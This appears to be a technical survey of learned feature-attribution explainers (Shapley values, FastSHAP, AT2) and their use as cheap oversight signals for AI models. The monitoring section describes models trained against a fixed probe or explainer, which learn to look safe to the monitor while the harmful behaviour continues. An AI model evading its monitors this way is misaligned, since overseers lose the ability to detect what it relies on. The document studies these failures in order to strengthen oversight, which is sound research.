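# Learned Feature-Attribution Explainers as Cheap Oversight Signals: Accuracy, Failure and Circularity

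## What is a learned explainer, and why use one to oversee a model?

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. These parts, or features, might be the words of a review, the regions of a photograph or the fields of a loan application. If a classifier rates a restaurant review as positive, an attribution might have a high score for "delicious", a small positive score for "friendly" and a negative score for "slow". The more careful methods for computing these scores take a lot of computation because they run the model many times on altered copies of the same input. A learned explainer, or amortized explainer, is a second model that researchers train to predict the scores directly. After training, it scores a new input in one pass, without repeated queries to the explained model (the model whose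 outputs are being explained).

These scores can help people oversee AI models, because a model can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares two image classifiers on a photograph of a horse. The attribution map for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the map for the other classifier mainly highlighted a source tag printed on the picture, which was correlated with horses in that dataset. Test accuracy is unlikely to reveal this problem, since the tag helps just as much on test photographs from the same collection.

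### Hiding a feature

Measuring a feature's contribution means comparing the model's output with the feature to its output without it, but most models cannot take an input with a missing value. A model that predicts mortality from age, blood pressure and income, for example, needs a number for each. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and showed that all of them simulate removal, either by filling in the missing values or by training a model that accepts them.

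Whatever a method does at this step amounts to choosing a value function, written $v(S)$: the rule for what the explained model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are available. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $x_S$ for the available features and $\bar S$ for the hidden ones. The simplest rule fills the hidden slots from a fixed baseline $r$, such as zeros or gray pixels:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

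Another rule averages over other data. It fills the hidden slots with values from randomly drawn examples, whatever the available features happen to be:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Researchers often call this the interventional choice. The conditional average, by contrast, only counts examples that match the input on the available features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

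These methods measure different things. A method with a fixed baseline measures each feature's contribution relative to that baseline, so the attribution depends on the baseline chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with the input (1, 1). Each feature gets half the credit against a baseline of (0, 0), while the second feature gets all of it against a baseline of (1, 0), and both attributions are correct.

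The difference between the other two rules matters more for oversight. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they averaged over other data, BMI got a score of zero, which is correct if the question is whether changing someone's BMI would change the prediction. When they used the conditional average, BMI got credit because knowing it tells you something about features the model uses.

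The interventional choice is better for an overseer who worries that a bank's model bases its decisions on a particular field. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and reset the top-ranked ones to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But if the bank removed ethnicity from the data and the model reconstructs it from other fields, the interventional score for ethnicity is zero by construction. Only the conditional average can reveal this, a use that Chen and colleagues also point out.

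Both choices have drawbacks. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the conditional choice requires further modeling of how the features relate to one another, while the interventional choice produces inputs outside the model's training distribution. For example, mixing one patient's age with another's weight and blood pressure can easily produce a patient who could not exist, and the score then depends partly on how the model treats such patients.

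Language models add a choice about which tokens can receive credit, because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and read their own earlier tokens as input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If every token is eligible, the French words before "noir" receive most of the credit for it, since they help predict what comes next. If the French words are held fixed and only the English words are eligible, the credit goes to "black". Across 120 factual questions, a model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Somebody debugging an invented fact in a summary could see most of the credit on the summary's own words and wrongly conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error.

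### The Shapley value

A value function gives one number for every set of features, while an attribution needs one number per feature. Converting one to the other is hard when features interact. Suppose a spam filter is given an email with two suspicious words, A and B. Its spam probability is 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only A available, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both, so together the words raise the output by 0.8. If we score each word by how much the probability falls when only that word is hidden, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, and the total of 1.0 is too high. If we score each by how much it raises the probability on its own, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2, and the total of 0.6 is too low.

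The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the features can arrive. When A comes first it adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and when it comes second it adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so A gets 0.5. B adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so B gets 0.3. The two scores sum to 0.8, exactly the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. This is the efficiency property: the scores always add up to the output with everything available minus the output with nothing available. For $d$ features, with $N$ as the full set, the formula is

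$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the set $S$. The fraction is the chance that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. He proved that it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are combined, the shares combine in the same way. This is a strong argument for the formula once $v$ is chosen, but the proof doesn't determine which $v$ to choose. BMI adds something under the conditional average and nothing under the interventional one, and the resulting scores both satisfy Shapley's conditions.

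Exact calculation is difficult because it may need the value of every possible set of features. Each feature is either in or out, so $d$ features make $2^d$ sets. Two words need 4 evaluations, ten need 1,024 and twenty need about a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly twenty features. A hundred-word review would need about $10^{30}$ evaluations. If the value function is an average, each evaluation may also take many runs of the model.

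In practice, people use sampling estimators such as the popular KernelSHAP, which draws random subsets of features and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on them. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested KernelSHAP on a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews built on BERT, a language model of modest size by current standards. With 200 samples, KernelSHAP took 3.47 seconds per review, over 150 times as long as running the classifier once. The word rankings were also close to useless. Two runs that differed only in their random seed agreed on about one of the top five words, and the rank correlation between them was 0.16. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took about two minutes.

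Their results give a reason to be suspicious of average error as a measure of quality. With only 25 samples, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, but the rank correlation was 0.04, so runs with nearly identical values produced almost unrelated rankings.

### Gradient attributions

Another family of methods takes less computation but requires access to the inside of the model. Running a neural network forward produces its output, and running it backward, as in training, produces the slope of that output with respect to every feature at once.

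| Method | Score for feature $i$ | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\dfrac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$ | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | $x_i \dfrac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$ | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_i - r_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + t\,(x - r)\big)\,dt$ | typically 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |

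The plain gradient is limited because it only measures how the output changes right around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both assign the feature zero attribution, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

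Their method, integrated gradients, fixes this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $r$ to the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, which is the efficiency property, here called completeness. A computer approximates the integral in steps, each taking a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough in most cases, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By comparison, following a single Shapley ordering for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the model, one for each pixel.

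Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ, however, so the first is not just a faster way to compute the second. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. A learned explainer is trained to reproduce a reference attribution that takes a lot of compute, so it follows whichever convention its makers chose for that reference.

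### Paying once

Amortization means doing a large computation once so that every later use takes little compute. Yang and colleagues computed stable Shapley estimates for a training set of reviews, then trained a BERT-based explainer to predict them from the text alone. About 5,000 examples were enough for good accuracy, and the explainer scored a new review in under 50 milliseconds.

Whether this saves compute depends on how many predictions need explaining. The stable estimates took about 184 seconds per Yelp review, so 5,000 of them take roughly 255 hours on one GPU. A developer who wants to look at a few hundred predictions would use less compute by running the stable method directly. For an overseer who wants to check a million, the stable method would take about 51,000 GPU hours, while the explainer would take about 14 on top of the initial 255. The saving is much smaller if the reference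 attribution takes little compute. A plain gradient takes a single backward pass, so there is no need for a learned explainer to predict it unless the overseer has no access to the model's internals. Amortizing is mainly useful for Shapley values and other scores that take hundreds or thousands of queries.

A learned explainer also gives the same scores each time it is run on the same input, which KernelSHAP does not. This is convenient, but it offers little reassurance about accuracy, since an explainer can give the same wrong scores every time.

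Learned explainers also exist for data other than restaurant reviews. FastSHAP (2021), which works on tabular data and images, learns Shapley values without precomputed examples. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes an estimator that uses a reasoning model's attention weights to score regions of an image in one forward pass. That is plausibly fast enough to attach an attribution to every output of a deployed model.

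### Monitoring and training

An overseer could use such scores for monitoring or for training. In monitoring, the explainer runs alongside the model and flags outputs that seem to rest on the wrong evidence, so that a person or a slower method can check them. In training, the scores become part of the objective, which rewards or penalizes the model according to what it relies on.

Attribution suits both uses because it is hard to see from outside what a model relies on. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model expresses from what it relies on, using the example of a model that screens résumés. A reader can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but whether the score depends on gender is determined by the model's internal computation. The model may well represent gender internally without using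 it. Checking outputs for forbidden content therefore won't reveal whether the score depends on gender. Measuring how the score responds to a change in gender will reveal this, and an attribution is meant to provide that measurement.

A monitor has to be right on the rare bad cases. Suppose one screening decision in 10,000 depends on gender. An explainer that is accurate on the other 9,999 and wrong on that one has a low average error but is useless as a monitor. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it minimizes average error, and a case that rare hardly affects the average. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that with enough data and a flexible enough explainer, the best solution to its training problem gives exact Shapley values "almost surely" under the training distribution, but the proof does not cover inputs that this distribution never produces,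 and those may be the ones an overseer worries about most. False alarms are also a problem when bad cases are this rare, because an explainer that wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary decisions will raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

A training signal is harder to get right because it must stay accurate while the model changes in response to it. Training favors any change that lowers the penalty, whether the model stops relying on gender or the explainer stops detecting that reliance. Fel and colleagues, who penalize attributions computed directly from the model, describe the result as a model "optimized against the very instrument used to observe it".

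This problem has been observed directly with a related tool, the probe. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's internal activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a fixed probe shifted the activations to the side that the probe classifies as safe, while the harmful behavior continued. Repeatedly refitting the probe during training reduced harmful behavior substantially, and a fresh probe could still detect the property afterward.

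Refitting may also work for learned explainers, but it would take more computation than refitting the probes. The probes could reuse the same labeled examples at every refit, because a harmful text stays harmful no matter how the model changes. A reference attribution, however, describes one particular model and may be out of date as soon as that model changes. Keeping the explainer current therefore means repeatedly querying the changed model, which amortization was supposed to make unnecessary.

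## How is a learned explainer trained?

The most direct way to train an explainer is to compute expensive attributions for a few thousand inputs and fit a network to them. Those attributions take most of the compute, and newer methods differ mainly in how they avoid it. (L2X and INVASE, which train a feature selector together with a network that predicts from the selected features, raise problems of their own.)

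### Copying precomputed scores

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, used a reference attribution that takes relatively little compute. For each training example, they run the explained model once on the full input and once more for each feature, with that feature set to zero or to its average value. They measure how much the loss (the penalty for being far from the correct answer) rises when the feature is missing, then divide by the total so that the scores for one input sum to 1:

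$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}, \qquad \Delta_i = \text{loss without feature } i \;-\; \text{loss with all features}$$

Computing the target shares for an example with $d$ features takes $d + 1$ model runs. For images, Schwab and Karlen recommend grouping neighboring pixels into regions, because removing a single pixel is unlikely to change the output much. The explainer takes the input and outputs its own shares, and training minimizes the difference between these and the target shares, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

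In the earlier spam filter example, the spam probability is 0.9 with both suspicious words, 0.5 with only A and 0.3 with only B. If the email is spam and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, hiding A raises the loss by ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 and hiding B by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The explainer would therefore learn to give A 65% of the credit and B 35%.

This target takes little compute to produce, but it has two weaknesses for oversight. Dividing by the total discards the size of the effect, so the scores sum to 1 whether the model's classification of an email hardly depends on any word or depends heavily on two. Hiding one feature at a time also misses redundant evidence. If a résumé reveals the applicant's gender through both a first name and a pronoun, hiding either one leaves the other in place, so both can score near zero even if the model relies heavily on gender.

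CXPlain also needs the correct answer for every training example, since it measures changes in loss. The explainer is trained so that it can work without correct answers, which nobody has yet for the inputs a deployed model handles. Schwab and Karlen train several explainers on resampled versions of the data, report the median score, and use the spread between explainers to measure uncertainty.

Yang and colleagues used Shapley values as the target, which deals with redundancy better because a feature's contribution counts both with and without the others present. They estimated each reference attribution from 25 random orders of the words in a review. Their explainer is a pretrained BERT network, separate from the classifier, that turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, $e_i$. A single linear layer then converts each embedding into a score:

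$$\hat\phi_i = W e_i + b$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the BERT network to minimize the squared difference between $\hat\phi_i$ and the reference score. Because BERT computes each embedding in the context of the whole review, the same word can get different scores in different reviews.

The approach works because reviews share patterns. Emotional words such as "delicious" tend to matter wherever they appear, so the explainer can learn their importance from other reviews. Rare words offer few examples to learn from, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their explainer may miss important low-frequency tokens. To address this, they start from the explainer's scores and refine them with contributions measured over a few fresh random orders. This requires some queries to the explained model, but fewer than starting from nothing. The limitation is worrying for an overseer because an unusual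 trigger word is the kind of feature a monitor should catch.

The same method works for gradient-based attributions. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) trained two explainers to reproduce integrated gradients and two to reproduce sampled Shapley values. The four models they explained classified movie reviews, news topics, logical relations between sentences, and paraphrases. To build each explainer, they copied the classifier's fine-tuned encoder, replaced the classification layer with a new layer that has one output per token position, and trained the network with squared error on between 25,000 and 108,000 precomputed attributions. The explainer needs one pass to produce an attribution, compared with 40 for integrated gradients with 20 steps.

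Schwarzenberg and colleagues caution that a network trained to imitate integrated gradients isn't guaranteed to satisfy completeness, as integrated gradients does by construction, or to be accurate on new data. In one positive movie review, their explainer gave the word "tormented" a strongly negative score, contrary to the integrated gradients. An overseer might accept that mistake because "tormented" sounds negative. The researchers recommend such explainers for uses that can tolerate errors, such as showing people which words of a search query probably mattered, and advise against them in critical cases that require guaranteed properties.

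### Learning Shapley values from subsets

FastSHAP trains an explainer to predict Shapley values without computing a single one in advance. Jethani and colleagues built it on a result that Charnes and colleagues published in 1988, which describes Shapley values as the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. Give each feature a score $\phi_i$, and predict the value of any subset by adding up the scores of its members. The Shapley values are the scores that make these predictions as accurate as possible, provided that they sum to the right total:

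$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{S} p(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty set, $N$ is the full set, and the sum runs over every subset in between. The weights are

$$p(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The spam filter shows why the constraint matters. With two words, the only subsets between the empty set and the full set are A alone and B alone, and they have equal weight. A alone raises the spam probability by 0.4 and B alone raises it by 0.2, so without the constraint the best scores would be 0.4 and 0.2. These sum to 0.6, but the constraint requires 0.8. Splitting the missing 0.2 evenly increases the squared error least and gives 0.5 and 0.3, the exact Shapley values.

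KernelSHAP solves this problem from scratch for every input. FastSHAP replaces the separate scores with the output of one network, with parameters $\theta$, and minimizes the average error over all inputs $x$ and classes $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

A training step has four parts:

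1. Draw an input, a class and a random subset of features.
2. Run the explainer to get a score for every feature.
3. Compute the value of the subset and compare it with the sum of the scores in that subset.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference.

A single subset of features shows only what those features' scores should add up to. The explainer learns individual scores because it is trained on many overlapping subsets and many similar inputs.

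The weights $p(S)$ determine how often training draws each subset, and very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With ten features, training draws a subset of size one nearly three times as often as a subset of size five. Since a single random subset gives a noisy signal, Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 subsets per input on tabular data. They also paired each subset with its complement, so a subset containing only age and income is paired with one containing every other feature. In tests on four datasets, pairing improved accuracy at every fixed number of subsets above one.

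#### Making the scores add up

The network's raw scores will not generally satisfy the constraint. Jethani and colleagues fix this with efficiency normalization, which measures the gap between the required total and the actual one and divides it equally among the features:

$$\phi_i^{\text{eff}} = \phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j\Big)$$

If an explainer predicts 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B but the scores should total 0.8, the gap is 0.2, and normalization adds half of it to each score, giving 0.5 and 0.3. Normalization is most useful when it is part of training. On census data, Jethani and colleagues found that the average distance from the true Shapley values was 0.050 without normalization, 0.041 when they applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they applied it both during and after training. They also tried penalizing the gap instead, but this generally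 made the estimates less accurate.

Jethani and colleagues prove that normalization never increases the total squared error of the scores, but it can increase the error for a single feature. Suppose the true scores are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and the explainer predicts 0.6 and 0.1. The predictions add up to 0.1 less than the true total, so normalization adds 0.05 to each, giving 0.65 and 0.15. The total squared error falls from 0.050 to 0.045, but the error for A grows from 0.10 to 0.15. An overseer who only cares about one sensitive feature could therefore get a worse answer after normalization. A correct total is also weak evidence that the individual scores are correct, because normalization produces the right total however inaccurate those scores are.

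#### The surrogate model

Training requires the value of a huge number of subsets, so FastSHAP needs a fast way to hide features. Its default is a surrogate model, a second network trained to imitate the explained model when some features are missing. The surrogate takes an input in which a special mask value replaces the hidden features. Its training loss is the KL divergence between the explained model's output on the full input and the surrogate's output on the masked one:

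$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\big\|\,g_\beta(x_S)\big)\Big]$$

where $g_\beta$ is the surrogate with parameters $\beta$. Suppose that a loan model assigns a default risk of 10% to half the applicants with a certain income and 30% to the other half. A surrogate that only has the income available cannot tell the two groups apart. Its best output is 20%, the average over all applicants with that income. In general, the perfect surrogate outputs the conditional average described in the previous section, and it does so in one pass instead of averaging over many background examples.

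This default matters for oversight because the conditional average can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, as it did with BMI. FastSHAP also works with other value functions. Jethani and colleagues trained it with the interventional average and with a fixed baseline.

The surrogate adds another source of error. It equals the conditional average only if its own training succeeds completely, and FastSHAP learns the Shapley values of whatever value function it is given. If the surrogate is wrong about a rare combination of features, even a perfectly trained explainer will reproduce the mistake.

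#### What the optimality theorem covers

The best possible explainer is exact "almost surely" under the training distribution, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. This follows from the form of the loss. Once normalization enforces the constraint, the loss is an average of separate least-squares problems, one for each pair of input and class. Each problem has a single solution, the Shapley values for that pair, so a network flexible enough to solve all of them at once minimizes the average.

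The theorem assumes enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimization, and real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Developers also cannot easily tell from the loss how close an explainer is to the exact Shapley values, because the lowest possible loss is usually above zero. In the spam example, the exact scores of 0.5 and 0.3 still miss the single-word values of 0.4 and 0.2 by 0.1 each, which leaves a loss of 0.01. A developer who sees a loss of 0.02 does not know whether it comes from a poor explainer or from interactions between features that no list of scores could capture. To find out, the developer needs accurate Shapley values for at least a few test inputs.

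FastSHAP also has to query the value function throughout training, which is difficult with large models. When Yang and colleagues adapted it to text, GPU memory limited them to small batches with 32 subsets per review, and they describe the resulting targets as unstable. Precomputed labels avoid this problem because a developer can produce them before training the explainer.

### Training on cheap, noisy labels

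*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that the labels used to train an explainer can be very inaccurate, as long as their errors average out. A developer runs a quick sampling estimator once on each training input, uses the rough result as the label, and trains the explainer with ordinary squared error.

In the spam example, the label that takes the least compute uses a single random order. If A comes first, the label is 0.4 for A and 0.4 for B. If B comes first, it is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. Each label comes up half the time, and neither is correct. The mean of the labels minimizes average squared error, so regression trains the explainer to predict 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, the exact Shapley values.

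In practice the explainer gets only one label per email, so it averages over similar emails rather than over repeated labels for the same email. This fails if the explainer memorizes every label, noise included, so Covert and colleagues kept the version that best predicted a separate set of noisy labels.

Two quantities describe how good a labeling method is. Write $\phi(x)$ for the exact attribution and $\tilde\phi(x)$ for the random label. The bias is the squared distance between the exact attribution and the average label, and the noise is how widely the labels scatter around their own average:

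$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_x\big\|\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi(x) \mid x]\big\|^2, \qquad \text{noise} = \mathbb{E}\big\|\tilde\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi(x) \mid x]\big\|^2$$

Let $\tilde{L}$ be the explainer's average squared error on the noisy labels, which a developer can measure, and $L$ its error on the exact attributions, which a developer cannot. Covert and colleagues prove that

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde{L} - \text{noise}} - \sqrt{\text{bias}}\Big)^2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \Big(\sqrt{\tilde{L} - \text{noise}} + \sqrt{\text{bias}}\Big)^2$$

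If the bias is zero, $L = \tilde{L} - \text{noise}$. The two errors then differ only by a constant, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount. If there is bias, an explainer that fits the average label perfectly brings $\tilde{L}$ down to the noise level, but its true error $L$ still equals the bias, which more data will not reduce.

For example, suppose the spam filter's labeling method is faulty because its sampler always puts A first. Every label is then 0.4 for A and 0.4 for B.

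| Labeling method | Noise | Bias | Lowest error on the labels | True error at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A always first | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The individual labels are equally far from the truth in both cases. Training on the biased labels produces a wrong explainer with a perfect training score. The noisy labels produce a correct explainer, even though its training score is worse. Checking the totals would not reveal the fault either, since the attributions in every label sum to 0.8.

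Label noise still slows training. For a simple linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with the noise and shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps. Noisier labels therefore require longer training or more examples, and the researchers expect the same for neural networks. Very high noise could in principle prevent the network from learning at all.

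They tested the idea on photographs divided into 196 patches, using several sampling estimators to produce the training labels. When the labels came from KernelSHAP or from random orders, the explainer's predictions were more accurate than the labels. This is possible because the average label limits the explainer's accuracy, and an individual noisy label can be much worse than that average. The result can therefore still be consistent with the view of Schwarzenberg and colleagues that an explainer can be no more faithful than the method that trained it.

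The third labeler, SGD-Shapley, failed because the explainer trained on its labels did worse than the labels themselves on all four measures: squared error, two kinds of correlation, and how often the scores had the correct sign. SGD-Shapley estimates each input's Shapley values through a series of small corrections, and earlier work had found it to be biased. Its labels often had the lowest squared error of the three methods, so a developer who compared labelers on accuracy alone might well have picked it.

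Covert and colleagues attribute this failure to bias, which probably isn't the whole explanation. The average squared error of a label equals the bias plus the noise, and a perfectly trained explainer would be left with only the bias, so even with biased labels it should be at least as accurate as they are. The network must therefore also have failed to learn the average label well. Either way, it is better to choose an unbiased labeling method, even if another has a smaller total error.

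The scale of the scores also affects training. Covert and colleagues trained explainers on Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every subset the same weight. A few images had much larger Banzhaf values than the rest and dominated the squared error, so the explainer could do well on average by getting those few right and predicting almost zero elsewhere. Its squared error was lower than the labels', but its feature rankings were worse. Rescaling each label to the same length improved the rankings but introduces some bias. The problem is smaller for Shapley values, partly because the efficiency property ties their total to the model's output.

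With equal compute, stochastic amortization and FastSHAP reached similar accuracy on the photographs, with FastSHAP slightly ahead at the largest budget. Stochastic amortization is simpler and works with any unbiased estimator. Its loss also tracks the error in the scores more directly. Covert and colleagues show that the guaranteed link between FastSHAP's loss and that error weakens as the number of features grows. Nearly all the compute in their method, stochastic amortization, goes into the labels. One round of training used about as much compute as 3.65 extra model queries per image, while KernelSHAP labels took at least 512. Zhang and colleagues developed a similar method, SimSHAP, at the same time, but it relies on one custom estimator of Shapley values.

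### Learning from attention weights

All of these explainers are networks that compute the scores from the input, but a language model already produces some relevant information as it runs. Each of its layers has several attention heads, which assign weights to the earlier tokens whenever the model generates a new one. These weights determine how much information each head takes from each token, so they are a natural place to look for attributions.

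Simply averaging them is unreliable, because heads do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, illustrate this with a question about the shortest field goal by a football kicker, Neil Rackers. One head in the model put high weight on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three field goals in the article. Two other heads focused on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score for a source $i$, which could be a token or a sentence, is

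$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the only things AT2 learns. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, that means 1,024 numbers.

The training signal comes from ablations, experiments that remove part of the input and measure the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a prompt and the model's response. They hide each source with a probability of one half by blocking attention to its tokens, then measure how likely the model is to give the same response. AT2 predicts the result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities, after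 a logit transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1. With 2,000 examples and 32 ablations each, the procedure takes about 64,000 forward passes.

Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task in question, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a reasoning model, to trace its final answers back to sentences in its intermediate reasoning. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has not saved the attention weights and has to recompute them.

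AT2's scores differ from Shapley values in ways that matter for oversight. AT2 is trained to maximize correlation, which does not change when all the scores double, so the scores show which sources mattered more within one response but not how much probability each accounts for. They have no fixed total, and a threshold that suits one response may not suit another. Their implied target is the Banzhaf value, because Banzhaf values are the additive scores that best fit the ablation results when each source is present with probability one half. Covert and colleagues prove this for the related problem of attributing predictions to training data. AT2 scores each source with a weighted sum of attention, which limits how closely it can approximate Banzhaf values.

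### Input-only and activation-reading explainers

AT2 and the streaming estimator for visual reasoning models are activation-reading explainers, which take the explained model's internal values as input. CXPlain, FastSHAP and the text explainers of Yang and colleagues and of Schwarzenberg and colleagues are input-only explainers. They take the same input as the explained model, sometimes with a class label, but none of its internal values.

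An input-only explainer can still be exact in principle, because a fixed model's attributions depend only on the input and the output being explained, and a flexible enough network could learn that relationship. But it must learn how the explained model responds to every kind of input, so these explainers tend to be large. Schwarzenberg and colleagues used networks about the size of the classifiers they explained, and Covert and colleagues' explainer for photographs has about 105 million parameters. AT2 needs far fewer because the language model has already done most of the processing.

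The two kinds also need different access to the explained model. Training an input-only explainer requires only the model's outputs, at least when the reference attribution is a Shapley value or another score based on hiding features. An outside auditor could build one for a commercial model available only through an online service, if the service returns probabilities. AT2 needs the attention weights for every response it scores, so in practice only the model's developer or someone else with a copy of the model can use it.

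Reading activations has limits because attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what later layers do with it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, who found that attention weights can often be changed without much effect on a model's output. AT2's coefficients are more trustworthy than raw attention because they were fitted to the effects of real ablations, but they are the same for every input. A head that carries important information in one kind of text but not in another gets the same coefficient in both.

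For oversight, the most important difference between input-only and activation-reading explainers is how they respond when the explained model changes. An input-only explainer stores everything it has learned about the model in its own parameters. If a developer retrains a résumé screener and it starts to rely on gender, the old explainer will still give the same résumé the same scores. Copying the classifier's encoder, as Schwarzenberg and colleagues did, does not help, because the copy does not change when the classifier is retrained. An activation-reading explainer receives different values when the model processes the résumé differently, so its scores can change. However, those scores are correct only if the relationship it learned between activations and ablation effects still holds in the new model.

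## How accurate are learned explainers on familiar inputs?

On inputs that resemble their training data, learned explainers are often as accurate as sampling methods that query the explained model hundreds or thousands of times per input. The evidence is stronger for tables and images than for text. Results are hard to compare directly because researchers measure accuracy differently, depending on what they have the computing power to calculate.

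### Tabular data

Tables with few columns allow the most direct test, because a researcher can run a sampling estimator until its output stops changing and treat the result as the true Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues did this for FastSHAP on datasets about people's income from a census (12 fields), customers in a bank's marketing campaign (17), online news articles (60) and companies that might go bankrupt (96). They then counted how many model evaluations other methods needed per input to match the accuracy FastSHAP reaches in one pass.

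| Sampling method | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP (news, census and bankruptcy data) |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250 to 1,000 |
| Random orders | 300 to 1,000 |
| Random orders with antithetical (paired) sampling | 200 to 500 |

The best sampling method, which needs 200 to 500 evaluations, is the fairer comparison, since nobody has to use plain KernelSHAP. Even against that method, the learned explainer saves a lot of computation. The saving also held for all three value functions that Jethani and colleagues tried on the marketing data, where the sampling methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations. An auditor who prefers the interventional average to the conditional one can therefore expect a similar advantage.

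The remaining errors are small, but so are the scores, because they divide up a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. For the bankruptcy data, the absolute errors over all 96 fields add up to 0.24 on average, which is only 0.0025 per field but almost a quarter of that maximum. For the census data, the total error is a smaller share of the maximum, at 0.09 over 12 fields.

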